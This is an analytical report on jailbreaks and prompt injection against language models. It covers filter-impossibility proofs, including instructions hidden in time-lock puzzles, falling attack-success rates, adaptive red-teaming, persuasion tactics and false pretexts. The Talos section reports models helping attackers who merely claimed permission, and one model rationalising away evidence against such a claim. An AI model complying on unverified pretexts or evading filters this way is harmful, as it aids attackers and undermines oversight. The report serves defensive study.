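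By 2026, the plain version of the attack had apparently stopped working on the leading models. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that these models had been hardened against straightforward harmful examples, but not against examples presented as a different kind of task. In *For Research Purpose Only* (2026), prompts with 256 examples had a 0% success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's filters blocked them before they reached the model, so the result doesn't show whether the model's training would have stopped them.

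Developers can also counter the examples with their own text, which can be evidence for the good author if the examples are evidence for the bad one. Anil and colleagues cut one attack's success rate from 61% to 2% by putting warnings before and after the prompt, and *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) proposes adding one fixed example of safe behaviour at the end.

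### Why no checker can be right every time

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no checker can reliably avoid these problems by screening answers before the user sees them. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property, unless every program has the property or none does.

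A program that runs a calculation and then deletes a file will delete it only if the calculation finishes. A checker that could always determine whether a program deletes files could therefore also determine whether any given calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can do this in every case. Language models can write programs, so no algorithm can check all their answers perfectly.

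Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, or to real answers, which have limited length. It also rules out only a checker that is right about every program. A developer could build one that rejects every program it can't verify. This would let nothing harmful through but would also reject a lot of harmless code, so in practice the theorem describes a trade-off with over-refusal.

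Glukhov and colleagues' second argument does cover answers of limited length. A user can ask a model to write its answer in a code that only the user can read, so any permitted text might be the coded form of a forbidden one. A checker that has to block forbidden texts in every possible code must therefore block everything or nothing. The proof assumes that the checker sees only the answer, and they note that it doesn't cover one that also sees the request. The model itself reads the request to use a code, so a developer can at least try to train it to decline.

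Training would probably have more trouble with their third argument, which is about what they call mosaic prompts. The pupil who wants the answers to Friday's quiz can break each question into small sums, ask about each sum in a new conversation, and put the results together at home. A homework assistant ought to answer each of these sums. Training the assistant to refuse them would make it useless, and it can't recognise the plan from any one conversation.

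However, the attacker has to know how the pieces fit together, and somebody who knows that may not need much help. Another model can do some of the assembling. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) shows that training another model on answers that a protected model's safeguards allow can bring out harmful abilities. By the paper's measure, training on 5,000 such answers recovered more than twice as much ability as putting 20 of them in a prompt.

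### Filters weaker than the model they guard

Providers often run a filter on each prompt before the model sees it. The filter has to use less computing power than the model, or it would double the computing power needed for every answer. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that for some models this difference lets attackers get past any such filter.

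In their proof, an attacker hides a harmful instruction inside an innocent prompt. There are many ways to write an innocent prompt, and the choice among them can carry information. For example, a question about leek soup could stand for 0 and one about potato soup for 1. With enough of these choices, the attacker can spell out an encrypted message in a prompt that looks like any other.

The attacker locks the message with a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve. The solver must square a number *r* *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by *N*, the product of two secret primes. With *r* = 2, *t* = 10 and *N* = 33, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 31, 4, 16, 25, 31, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16.

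Whoever made the puzzle can take a shortcut because they know that 33 is 3 × 11. They multiply 2 by 10 (each prime minus one) to get 20, find that 2¹⁰ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, and compute 2⁴ = 16. With enormous primes and a very large *t*, a powerful model has time to do all the squaring, but a filter with less compute doesn't, so it can't distinguish the prompt from a real question about soup.

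The proof holds only if nobody can speed up the squaring without knowing the primes, even with many computers working at once. A large quantum computer could find the primes and break this puzzle. Ball and colleagues point to alternatives based on the "learning with errors" problem, which cryptographers hoped in 2025 would resist quantum computers.

Two other versions of the proof defeat more powerful filters, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker. One assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse, and the other assumes that public-key encryption is possible. All of these assumptions are unproved. One-way functions, for instance, can exist only if P ≠ NP, which remains an open problem. If an assumption turned out to be false, the proof that relies on it would fail, but this wouldn't show that filters work.

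The bigger limitation is that the proof concerns a model built to look for hidden puzzles, solve them and obey the result. Ball and colleagues admit that this is contrived, but point out that security flaws have seemed contrived before and later cost people millions. The proof also gives no reason to give up on training. They conclude that outside filters alone can't make a model safe, so developers have to put the judgment into the model itself, as safety training tries to do.

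Two proofs from 2026 rely on smoothness instead of cryptography. One of them, *The Defense Trilemma*, considers programs that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it. If such a program leaves safe prompts unchanged and rewrites similar prompts in similar ways, it must also let some borderline prompts through unchanged. The result doesn't cover filters that simply reject prompts, and it isn't about training.

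*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) addresses the model's own weights, treating the model as an extremely smooth function whose values in any small region determine its values everywhere else. If the ideal behaviour for harmful inputs and the ideal behaviour for harmless ones come from two different functions of this kind, no single setting of the weights can match both exactly. But a developer doesn't need an exact match, and the proof doesn't establish how close a model could come.

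### The cost of finding an attack

All these proofs are about whether an attack exists, and we can infer little from them about how hard it is to find. Trying every possible key is certain to break 128-bit encryption, for example, but at a trillion guesses a second it would take about ten billion billion years. Banks rely on encryption anyway, because security engineers count a defence as a success when breaking it costs more than the attacker could gain.

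This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from the proofs that safety training is pointless, but it doesn't show that training makes attacks as hard as code-breaking. Adding one bit to an encryption key doubles the attacker's work, whereas halving α in the mixture model adds only about seven sentences to the prompt when β is 0.1.

A prompt's length also doesn't measure how hard it is to find, since most prompts of that length do nothing. Wolf and colleagues found theirs by sampling from a model trained to behave badly. This was easy with Llama 2 because its weights are public, and the prompts worked even though the badly behaved model was only a stand-in for the bad author. Against a closed model, an attacker may have to guess more.

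If each attempt costs *c* and works with probability *p*, the average cost of a success is *c*/*p*. At 50 cents per attempt, training that lowers *p* from one in 20 to one in 20,000 raises the average cost from $10 to $10,000. That would deter a bored teenager but might not deter a criminal gang. The provider can also raise *c*, for example by closing accounts that keep sending suspicious requests, so that the attacker has to keep opening new ones.

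An average like this hides large differences between requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) analyses earlier data on attackers who try repeatedly. For most of the models, the overall success rate kept rising with more attempts but at a slowing pace, as one would expect if some requests get through after a few attempts while others may take a great many.

A jailbreak that works on one request may work on many others, and whoever finds it can post it online. Others can then reuse it with almost no effort until the provider responds. Attackers can also automate the search for new ones. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) found that these heavily trained models still produced harmful answers under sustained automated attack.

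Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating attacks as a security problem, where the provider expects some to succeed and limits what they can achieve. For example, the provider can monitor users and keep untrusted text away from sensitive data and tools. The protection needed depends on the harm an attack could do. If each successful attack cost the attacker $10,000, that would be enough to deter people from getting a chatbot to insult them, but far too little if a single success could help someone kill thousands of people.

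## How far attack rates have fallen

Measured success rates for indirect prompt injection fell sharply between November 2025 and July 2026. The security firm Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, against these attacks. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. With ten attempts, at least one succeeded 33.6% of the time, and with a hundred, 63%. These rates were low for the time, since rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 had rates as high as 92%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with the model in July 2026, gave rates of 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% for fifteen.

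The 4.7% and 0.2% attack rates, measured eight months apart, come from different benchmarks. Opus 4.5 was tested on an older Gray Swan set called Agent Red Teaming. Anthropic's models had scored at or near the maximum on it for several releases, so it no longer distinguished between them. Anthropic switched to a new set with Claude Sonnet 5 in June 2026. The twentyfold fall therefore reflects changes in both the models and the attacks, and we can't tell how much each contributed.

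### The same attacks on different models

Anthropic, Gray Swan, the British and American governments' AI testing bodies and several other developers built the new benchmark. It grew out of a public competition in which people attacked 13 models. The benchmark has 28 scenarios, in which an agent writes code, operates a computer or uses other tools. Competitors tried to plant instructions that would make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, destroy files or send money. Anthropic then removed duplicates and selected 1,130 attacks that had worked well across the target models.

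These are the chances that at least one of fifteen attempts succeeds. Most come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5, and the figure for Fable 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*:

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2.8% |
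| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, so Anthropic cut the rate on identical attacks by almost two thirds in two months. The gap between companies is larger. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, a higher rate than fifteen attempts achieved against Opus 5. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so any bias from this difference would work against Claude. The most capable GPT-5.6 variant resisted attacks best within its family, whereas in the verse study some of the smallest models refused most reliably.

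OpenAI caught up somewhat in September. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that attacks succeeded within fifteen attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for Sol is higher than the 20.0% in Anthropic's test because OpenAI used a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks, some of them newer. Astra's 8.5% therefore can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%, but OpenAI did cut its own rate by about two thirds. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards enabled, so training may not account for the whole drop.

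The rates in the table describe models that are already one or two versions old. In September, Anthropic called Mythos 5.1 its most robust model yet on the Gray Swan benchmark, and in November, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviewed the system card for its successor.

### What repeated attempts reveal

The reported rates are consistently lower than the earlier formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, would predict:

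| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The shortfall arises because successes cluster in certain scenarios. Suppose Opus 4.5 was immune in 37% of scenarios and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success in the rest. The average success rate for a single attempt would be 0.63 × 7.5%, or 4.7%. The attacker would have succeeded in 34% of scenarios after ten attempts and in 63% after a hundred, which is every scenario where success was possible. These figures almost exactly match the reported ones. Other mixtures would fit too, but any mixture that fits well must include some scenarios that are far harder to attack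 than others.

Anthropic's other tests show the clustering directly. In one, Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen in 14 scenarios, and an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each. Of the 2,800 attempts, 15 (0.54%) succeeded, all in the same scenario, where the success rate was 7.5%.

Successful attacks were even more concentrated in a test of browsing agents. Attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in 3.7% of attempts, and all the successes came from 11 of the 129 scenarios. In those 11, about 43% of attempts succeeded.

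This is reassuring for a user whose agent works mostly in the safe scenarios, and gives the developer a short list of weaknesses to fix. But an attacker who finds a weak scenario can keep using it, and their success rate may be many times the published average.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of attacks tends to make a new model look safer than it is, because the model may already have learned to catch them, as Ye and colleagues noted. The people who wrote the attacks were also trying to fool other models. Anthropic warns that Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the Gray Swan benchmark is not directly comparable with the others, because some of the attacks were made to fit that model. Competitors had attacked it while the benchmark's attacks were being collected.

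In *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper that Anthropic cites on the weakness of fixed tests, Nasr and colleagues examined twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of these, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. When the researchers tuned their attacks to each defence, they got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The twelve were a mixture of prompts, filters and training methods, so we can't infer from the result how a heavily trained model of 2026 would do, but it is a good reason to distrust a low rate from a fixed test.

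Anthropic's adaptive tests use Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks through search, reinforcement learning and human advice. In coding tasks, Shade succeeded in 7.03% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.56% against Opus 5, with reasoning switched on for both models. Anthropic calls the set-up permissive because the attacker practises on the test scenarios and gets 200 tries at each. Real attackers rarely know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts may get them caught.

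The coding test was also easier than it sounds, because Anthropic had trained the attacker against earlier models before using it on the new ones. That training prepared it well for the scenarios, but it hadn't been trained on Opus 5's mistakes.

The difficulty of an adaptive test also depends on the attacker's strength. In February 2026, none of 200 attempted attacks on Opus 4.6 in coding succeeded, VentureBeat reported. By July, Shade could successfully attack the later Opus 4.8 in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The newer model may have been weaker in some respects, but a better attacker is the more likely explanation.

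The same February report had much worse figures for computer use. A single attempt against Opus 4.6 worked 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded in 78.6% of scenarios. If the February test used the same number of scenarios as the July one, 78.6% would be 11 of 14. Opus 4.8 failed in 7 of the 14 and Opus 5 in one, so the improvement seems to have been fairly steady.

Attack success rates have fallen unevenly for browsing. The browsing test uses attacks written by professional red-teamers, who are paid to look for weaknesses, and Anthropic keeps its scenarios out of training. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks succeeded in 50.7% of attempts against Sonnet 4.6, 31.5% against Opus 4.8 and 5.9% against Mythos Preview. Anthropic's later figures were 0.93% for Sonnet 5 and 3.7% for Opus 5,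 but 29.7% for Mythos 5, much higher than for Mythos Preview.

According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 set a record on Gray Swan's benchmark when it was released. That benchmark alone was a badly misleading guide to how the model performed when browsing. Whatever Anthropic did for Sonnet 5 worked extremely well in browsers, but the company either didn't do the same for Mythos 5 or didn't get the same result.

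OpenAI has been more explicit about its training. It trains models against GPT-Red, its automated attacker, and scaled this up for GPT-6 Astra. In OpenAI's own tests, the share of indirect injections that Astra resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On the Gray Swan attacks, it fell by a factor of about three. The two tests count successes differently, so the exact gap doesn't mean much, but we would expect a larger gain on OpenAI's own test if some of the training had taught Astra to handle GPT-Red in particular.

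Another of OpenAI's tests gives some evidence that the training generalises. The company gave an agent access to a simulated message board where posts urged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the posts in 52% of runs, while Astra read some of them but never followed them. OpenAI had repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so Sol's rate is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use.

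### Progress against jailbreaks is less clear

Most of these figures concern prompt injection. For jailbreaks, the system cards show smaller and less regular gains.

Anthropic tested Opus 5 in twelve scenarios about election abuse, such as passing off invented claims as news. A simulated user started with mild requests and gradually asked for more. Across 120 conversations, Opus 5 responded appropriately 91% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 90% of the time, give or take about four points. Over the same two months, the success rate of injections against coding agents fell by a factor of twelve.

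Opus 5 refused plainly malicious requests about as often as Opus 4.8 when working as a coding agent (89.0% versus 89.4%), but more often when operating a computer (93.8% versus 81.7%). The increase came mainly from requests to compile information on private individuals or forge documents, which Opus 5 declined more often. None of these requests were disguised, so the figures are more a measure of what the models will refuse than of how well they resist attempts to get around a refusal.

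It makes sense that injections would be easier to train away, because a developer can reward the model for ignoring every instruction in a web page and check automatically whether it did. A user's harmful request, by contrast, may look just like a harmless one. However, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat and failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. The direct attacks in such tests include users trying to override a developer's instructions, which is a narrower problem than talking a model into harm.

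OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resisted known jailbreaks much better than its predecessors. Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to Astra's training. OpenAI also reports better results against attackers that read Astra's answers and changed their approach over several turns. In that test, attackers have a budget of *n* attacks, and a model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of them, so small weaknesses matter a lot when *n* is large.

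Persistence still helps the attacker, as the red-team study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 showed. The blog SuperAlign cites independent tests on several models in which jailbreak success rose from under 10% to more than 70% when attackers could keep adjusting their attacks.

### What external safeguards add

External safeguards act on a model's inputs, its outputs, or what it can do, without changing its weights.

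A classifier is a separate program, often a smaller model, that looks for signs of an attack. It may check the user's prompt, a web page the agent has just opened, or an action the agent is about to take. Many of Anthropic's products check incoming material with what the company calls probes, which flag text that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activations, and it also searches past conversations for signs of abuse.

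Permission limits restrict what an agent can do even if an attack succeeds. If the assistant that summarises the leek soup recipe can't send email, a planted instruction can't make it email the user's address book to a stranger. A more elaborate approach tracks where each piece of information came from and stops untrusted text from triggering sensitive actions. Microsoft's FIDES does this, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. FIDES applies its rules deterministically, so clever wording can't get around them in the cases they cover. The drawback is that the agent can't do some things its user would have wanted.

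A confirmation step makes the agent ask the user before it does something consequential, such as paying a bill. OpenAI tested this in simulated offices with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. A confirmation policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% of the relevant cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. The policy is text that the model has to follow, so it depends on training too. The test mostly measured carelessness, since nobody was necessarily trying to trick the agent.

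Anthropic's card allows a rough separation of the two contributions, because it gives results for the same models with and without safeguards. These are the success rates with reasoning switched on, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded:

| Setting | Safeguard tested | Model | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, 40 scenarios | Probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23) | 2.09% (15) |
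| Coding, 40 scenarios | Probes | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13) | 0.18% (4) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Probes | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7) | 5.11% (8) |
| Computer use, 14 scenarios | Probes | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1) | 0.25% (1) |
| Browsing, 129 scenarios | Auto mode | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81) | 0.08% (1) |
| Browsing, 129 scenarios | Auto mode | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11) | 0% (0) |

In computer use, the change of model did nearly all the work. Moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 cut the rate by a factor of 13, while adding probes to Opus 4.8 cut it by less than a third. In coding, too, the new model helped more than the probes did. A company that could do nothing about injections by changing the model itself would not get these results. (Opus 5 is also a more capable model, so better safety training may not explain the whole difference.)

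In browsing, by contrast, safeguards lowered the attack rate more than the new model did. Auto mode, which combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions, cut Opus 4.8's rate by a factor of almost 400, while the new model alone cut it by a factor of about nine. Anthropic notes that an attack has to defeat both layers of auto mode, and that its browsing product always runs with at least the probes, so no customer is exposed to the 3.7% rate.

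Classifiers are also much quicker to add than safety training. After a jailbreak of Fable 5 led the US government to impose export controls, Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). That figure covers one known technique, so, like other fixed tests, it doesn't measure how well the defense would stop new attacks.

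A zero attack rate for the combined system can also be misleading. A vendor hired by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Opus 5 in auto mode and recorded no successful attacks. The security blogger wunderwuzzi (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, then built an attack for one task and reported success rates of 60% to 80% on a small sample. Both results can be right, because an average over many scenarios may miss a single bad one. Auto mode's safeguard also replaces the prompts that ask a person to approve each action. wunderwuzzi recommends still running agents in an isolated environment and watching what they do.

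### Whether the problem can be solved

The pessimists have mostly said that prompt injection will never go away completely, which is compatible with everything above. OpenAI said in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre takes the same view of fixes at the model level. According to SuperAlign, the agency's reason is that current architectures can't reliably separate data from instructions. This is the role confusion that Ye and colleagues describe, and the agency's claim applies only to models that work this way.

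Bruce Schneier's position has shifted since August 2025, when he wrote that there were "zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025). After seeing the Opus 5 results, he still called prevention "impossible in the general case" but added that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases" (Schneier, 2026).

One of Schneier's readers disputed the first half of his judgement, arguing that the paper behind it was about jailbreaks and that other architectures might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader has a point, because the existing proofs rest on assumptions that real models may not meet, and so they don't justify the word "impossible". The second half of the judgement fits the measurements well.

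No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the 129 browser scenarios. The Decoder gave the most optimistic reading of this result in a headline suggesting that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, though its article explains that the result holds only with auto mode on. The sample is also too small to support the headline. If auto mode failed in 2% of scenarios like these, it would still have about a 7% chance of getting through all 129 without a failure. The test also included only scenarios that Anthropic's testers had thought of.

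An attack success rate that is low for a single user can still be high enough for an attacker who reaches many agents. PYMNTS reported a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker against an Anthropic model and described it as a meaningful risk. At that rate, an agent that faced one strong attack a week would be compromised about once every two years. An attacker who planted an instruction where 100,000 agents would read it could expect about 1,000 of them to follow it.

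## Persuasion, false pretexts and claims of authority

Most of the attacks counted in those rates came from professionals, competition entrants or programs built to find weaknesses. An ordinary user can still try tactics that work on people, such as flattery, a false title or a plausible excuse.

### Seven principles of persuasion

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested such methods on three reasoning models: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The study, from the Wharton School, appeared in the journal PNAS in May 2026. It uses seven principles of persuasion from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who also co-wrote the study.

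The researchers asked the three models how to make six regulated substances. For each of the seven principles, they wrote two prompts. One used the principle, and the other was a control meant to match it in length, tone and context. They ran every combination of model, substance, principle and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

Compliance rose from 35.3% with the control prompts to 51.3% with the persuasive ones. It rose for all 21 pairs of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. These are the averages for each principle:

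| Principle | What the prompt appeals to | Control | Persuasion | Increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Consistency with something the model has already done | 47% | 83% | 36 |
| Unity | A shared identity, such as family | 23% | 45% | 22 |
| Social proof | What other people do | 57% | 76% | 19 |
| Authority | Deference to an expert | 25% | 35% | 10 |
| Scarcity | An opportunity that is about to end | 54% | 63% | 9 |
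| Liking | Praise | 19% | 26% | 7 |
| Reciprocity | A favour the model should return | 24% | 31% | 7 |

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of the principles, because the size of each effect depended a lot on how they had turned the principle into a prompt. The control results support this warning, since compliance without any persuasion ranged from 19% to 57%, a gap larger than any of the increases.

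In the researchers' example, the control prompt for commitment is just the question, with nothing around it. It got compliance 47% of the time, more than the persuasive prompts for unity, authority, liking or reciprocity. An attacker using one of those four prompts would apparently have done better to ask the question alone. Perhaps an odd story around a request makes it look more suspicious, and the appeal to family or expertise only partly offsets this. The experiment shows that persuasion helps when the rest of the prompt is fixed, but not that a persuasive prompt always works better than a plain one.

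Commitment did work far better than asking the plain question. The attacker first asked for something related but less sensitive, got an answer, and then made the real request. The first answer is an example of compliance in the conversation, and Anil and colleagues had already found that such examples make further compliance more likely, so the technique can work without any desire for consistency.

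The absolute rates are a poor guide to how often models give dangerous help, because the researchers used a pilot to pick substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained. This was sensible, since a rate that starts at 100% can't rise, but it leaves open whether flattery would work on requests that a model always refuses. The grading, done by a language model, was also imperfect. It sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers that held back details such as quantities, and full answers, and its grades correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. The same model graded both halves of each pair, so its errors probably affect the measured increase less than the rates themselves.

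Claude Haiku 4.5 responded slightly more safely when Bisconti and colleagues put requests into verse, but all seven principles of persuasion raised its compliance. Resistance to one kind of rewording evidently doesn't carry over to every other kind.

Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models. They think the most likely explanation is that models learn these responses from training text, which is full of people who defer to experts, return favours and go easier on their own group. Developers then reward answers that seem polite and cooperative, which may strengthen these patterns.

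### Why the earlier result was larger

The same team had previously tested GPT-4o mini in 28,000 conversations, where persuasion raised compliance from 33.4% to 72.1%. That increase of 39 points, compared with 16 in the new study, does not necessarily mean that reasoning models are less than half as easy to persuade.

But the request and the scoring changed along with the model. The researchers describe the earlier request, to insult the user, as easier. They changed the scoring because newer models often hedge, and a simple yes or no misses much of what they do. On a two-level scale, a partial answer has to count as either a success or a failure, so the same behaviour could produce different rates in the two studies.

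Meincke and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are "more resistant, but not truly or consistently resistant". Their data show that the resistance is inconsistent. Reasoning may well make models more resistant, but they ran the new models only with reasoning switched on, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the other differences between the old model and the new ones. The models sometimes identified the tactic in their chain of thought, and one wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up". Recognizing flattery in this way could give a model grounds to refuse.

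### Federal investigators and real attackers

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested public chatbots under cover in spring 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, investigators got ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok to produce information that could help someone plan an attack. Two chatbots gave information about attacks with explosives and two about attacks on the electrical grid, each in less than twelve hours. The requests triggered safeguards every time, such as refusals, deleted information or suspended accounts, but the investigators got around them with common techniques.

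The consultant Markus Brinsa recounts in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026) that the investigators posed as ordinary people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts from published research, which failed on all four platforms. They then improvised follow-ups based on each chatbot's answers, and these worked. A test that stopped after the prewritten prompts would have given all four chatbots a perfect score.

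GAO has not published its techniques, so outsiders can't tell how much false pretexts contributed to its results. Anthropic's reply suggests that they contributed something. *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026) reports that the company doesn't dispute that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request, though it said it couldn't verify GAO's findings. Google replied that the tests used earlier models.

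The plans also contained mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place, but GAO still considered them viable after checking them through site visits and with experts. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that the investigators tested each platform only once and did not disclose which one produced which plan. Four successful attempts out of four show that the safeguards' failure was not rare in April 2026, but these results can't be used to rank the companies or estimate a useful failure rate for any of them.

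Criminals use pretexts too. *Keep going bro you've got this*, published by Cisco Talos, a security research group, in August 2026, analyses logs of prompts that attackers left on machines running AI coding tools. Most of the time the attacker just said something like "I'm allowed to do this", and the model complied. Talos found no sophisticated tricks. Claiming to own the target was one of the most common methods. Other attackers said they were taking part in a capture-the-flag contest, where people practise hacking on targets set up for the purpose, or in a bug bounty, where a company pays outsiders to report its security flaws.

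One operator was building a system to email tens of millions of old addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". It kept its main objection when the operator argued that the plan was legal. Then the operator claimed that the addresses belonged to former users of its own service. The model reversed its judgement because of that claim alone, and made up an innocent explanation for the evidence against it.

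Some models did ask for proof of permission, but not consistently. They told the user that testing a company's systems without permission would be illegal, and asked for a link to the bug bounty or a written agreement. In one operator's logs, a model refused to attack a live website without written authorisation, while in other conversations users got help with password attacks just by saying "it's my own site".

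Talos reports cases but no success rate, and its sample probably makes the models look worse than they are, because an attacker who gave up after the first refusal would leave little evidence. In Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), Cisco's Biasini advises companies, "Don't trust model guardrails". That is good advice for network defenders, who have to plan for the attackers that models do help, but it doesn't show how many attackers the models turn away.

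### When honest and dishonest messages are identical

Some of these failures may not be due to flaws in the training. A security tester who owns a server and a thief who claims to own it can type the same words. A model that sees only the text has to treat them alike, however capable it is. Answering at random doesn't help, because a model that helps half the honest users will also help half the thieves, who can try again.

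The best the developer can do is choose a policy for everyone who sends that message. Suppose a share *p* of the senders is malicious. Helping an honest sender does an amount of good *b*, and helping a malicious one does an amount of harm *h*. The average value of complying is then

(1 − *p*) · *b* − *p* · *h*

which is positive only while

*h*/*b* < (1 − *p*)/*p*

| Share of senders who are malicious (*p*) | Complying is worthwhile while harm is less than |
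|---|---|
| 0.002 | 499 times the benefit |
| 0.02 | 49 times the benefit |
| 0.2 | 4 times the benefit |
| 0.5 | the benefit |

Here *p* is the share of liars among people who send this particular message, which may be very different from the share among all users. It can also change quickly. Suppose 1,000 pupils tell the homework assistant that the teacher has cancelled Friday's quiz, and two of them are lying, so *p* is 0.002. Then other pupils hear that the excuse works. The following week, 998 honest pupils and 250 liars send the message, and *p* rises to about 0.2.

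If helping a liar does 50 times as much harm as helping an honest pupil does good, the assistant should give out the answers in the first week and refuse in the second. The messages and the honest pupils' behavior are the same in both weeks. If a developer trained the assistant on the first week's conversations, it would learn to give out the answers and would wrongly keep doing so in the second week.

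This differs from competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, the two failures that Wei and colleagues described, in which the model had what it needed to recognise a harmful request. When a request relies on a false pretext, the model lacks a fact that is outside the text, so more training on the text can't supply it.

But the argument explains less of the evidence than one might expect. Praise is almost no evidence of whether a person can be trusted with a recipe for a regulated substance, so an ideal model would answer the flattering prompt and its control in the same way. Any increase in compliance from such prompts is a mistake that better training could in principle remove. The emailer's logs also contained evidence against the claim about former users, and the model explained it away. The argument applies much better to claims of ownership, at least when nothing else in the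 conversation contradicts them.

*h* should also count only the harm that the model's help adds. According to GAO, the information in its tests wasn't new, but the chatbots assembled it in hours rather than the weeks or months it might otherwise have taken. Talos describes an attacker who gave up on a model that kept refusing and got the work done with an uncensored one. Where such a substitute is just as good, refusing prevents little harm and still makes the model less useful to honest users. A refusal prevents much more harm when only the strongest models can do the task.

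### Ways round the missing information

A provider can obtain the missing fact. If the school let the assistant read the teacher's calendar, the excuse would stop working and honest pupils would still get answers. When nobody can check the claim itself, checking the user's identity can serve the same purpose. Anthropic uses classifiers to block some chemical and biological requests but can exempt approved users, and its limits on cybersecurity help vary by access level.

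Verification makes things worse for anyone who can't or won't verify. Suppose that 900 of 998 honest senders prove who they are and none of the 250 attackers can. That leaves 98 honest senders and 250 attackers unverified, so helping this group is worthwhile only if the harm from helping an attacker is less than about 0.4 times the benefit of helping an honest sender. Students, hobbyists and people who want to keep their identity private would mostly end up in this group. A verified person can also lose control of their account or lie about what they are doing. Checking the emailer's identity, for instance, would not have shown where the addresses came from.

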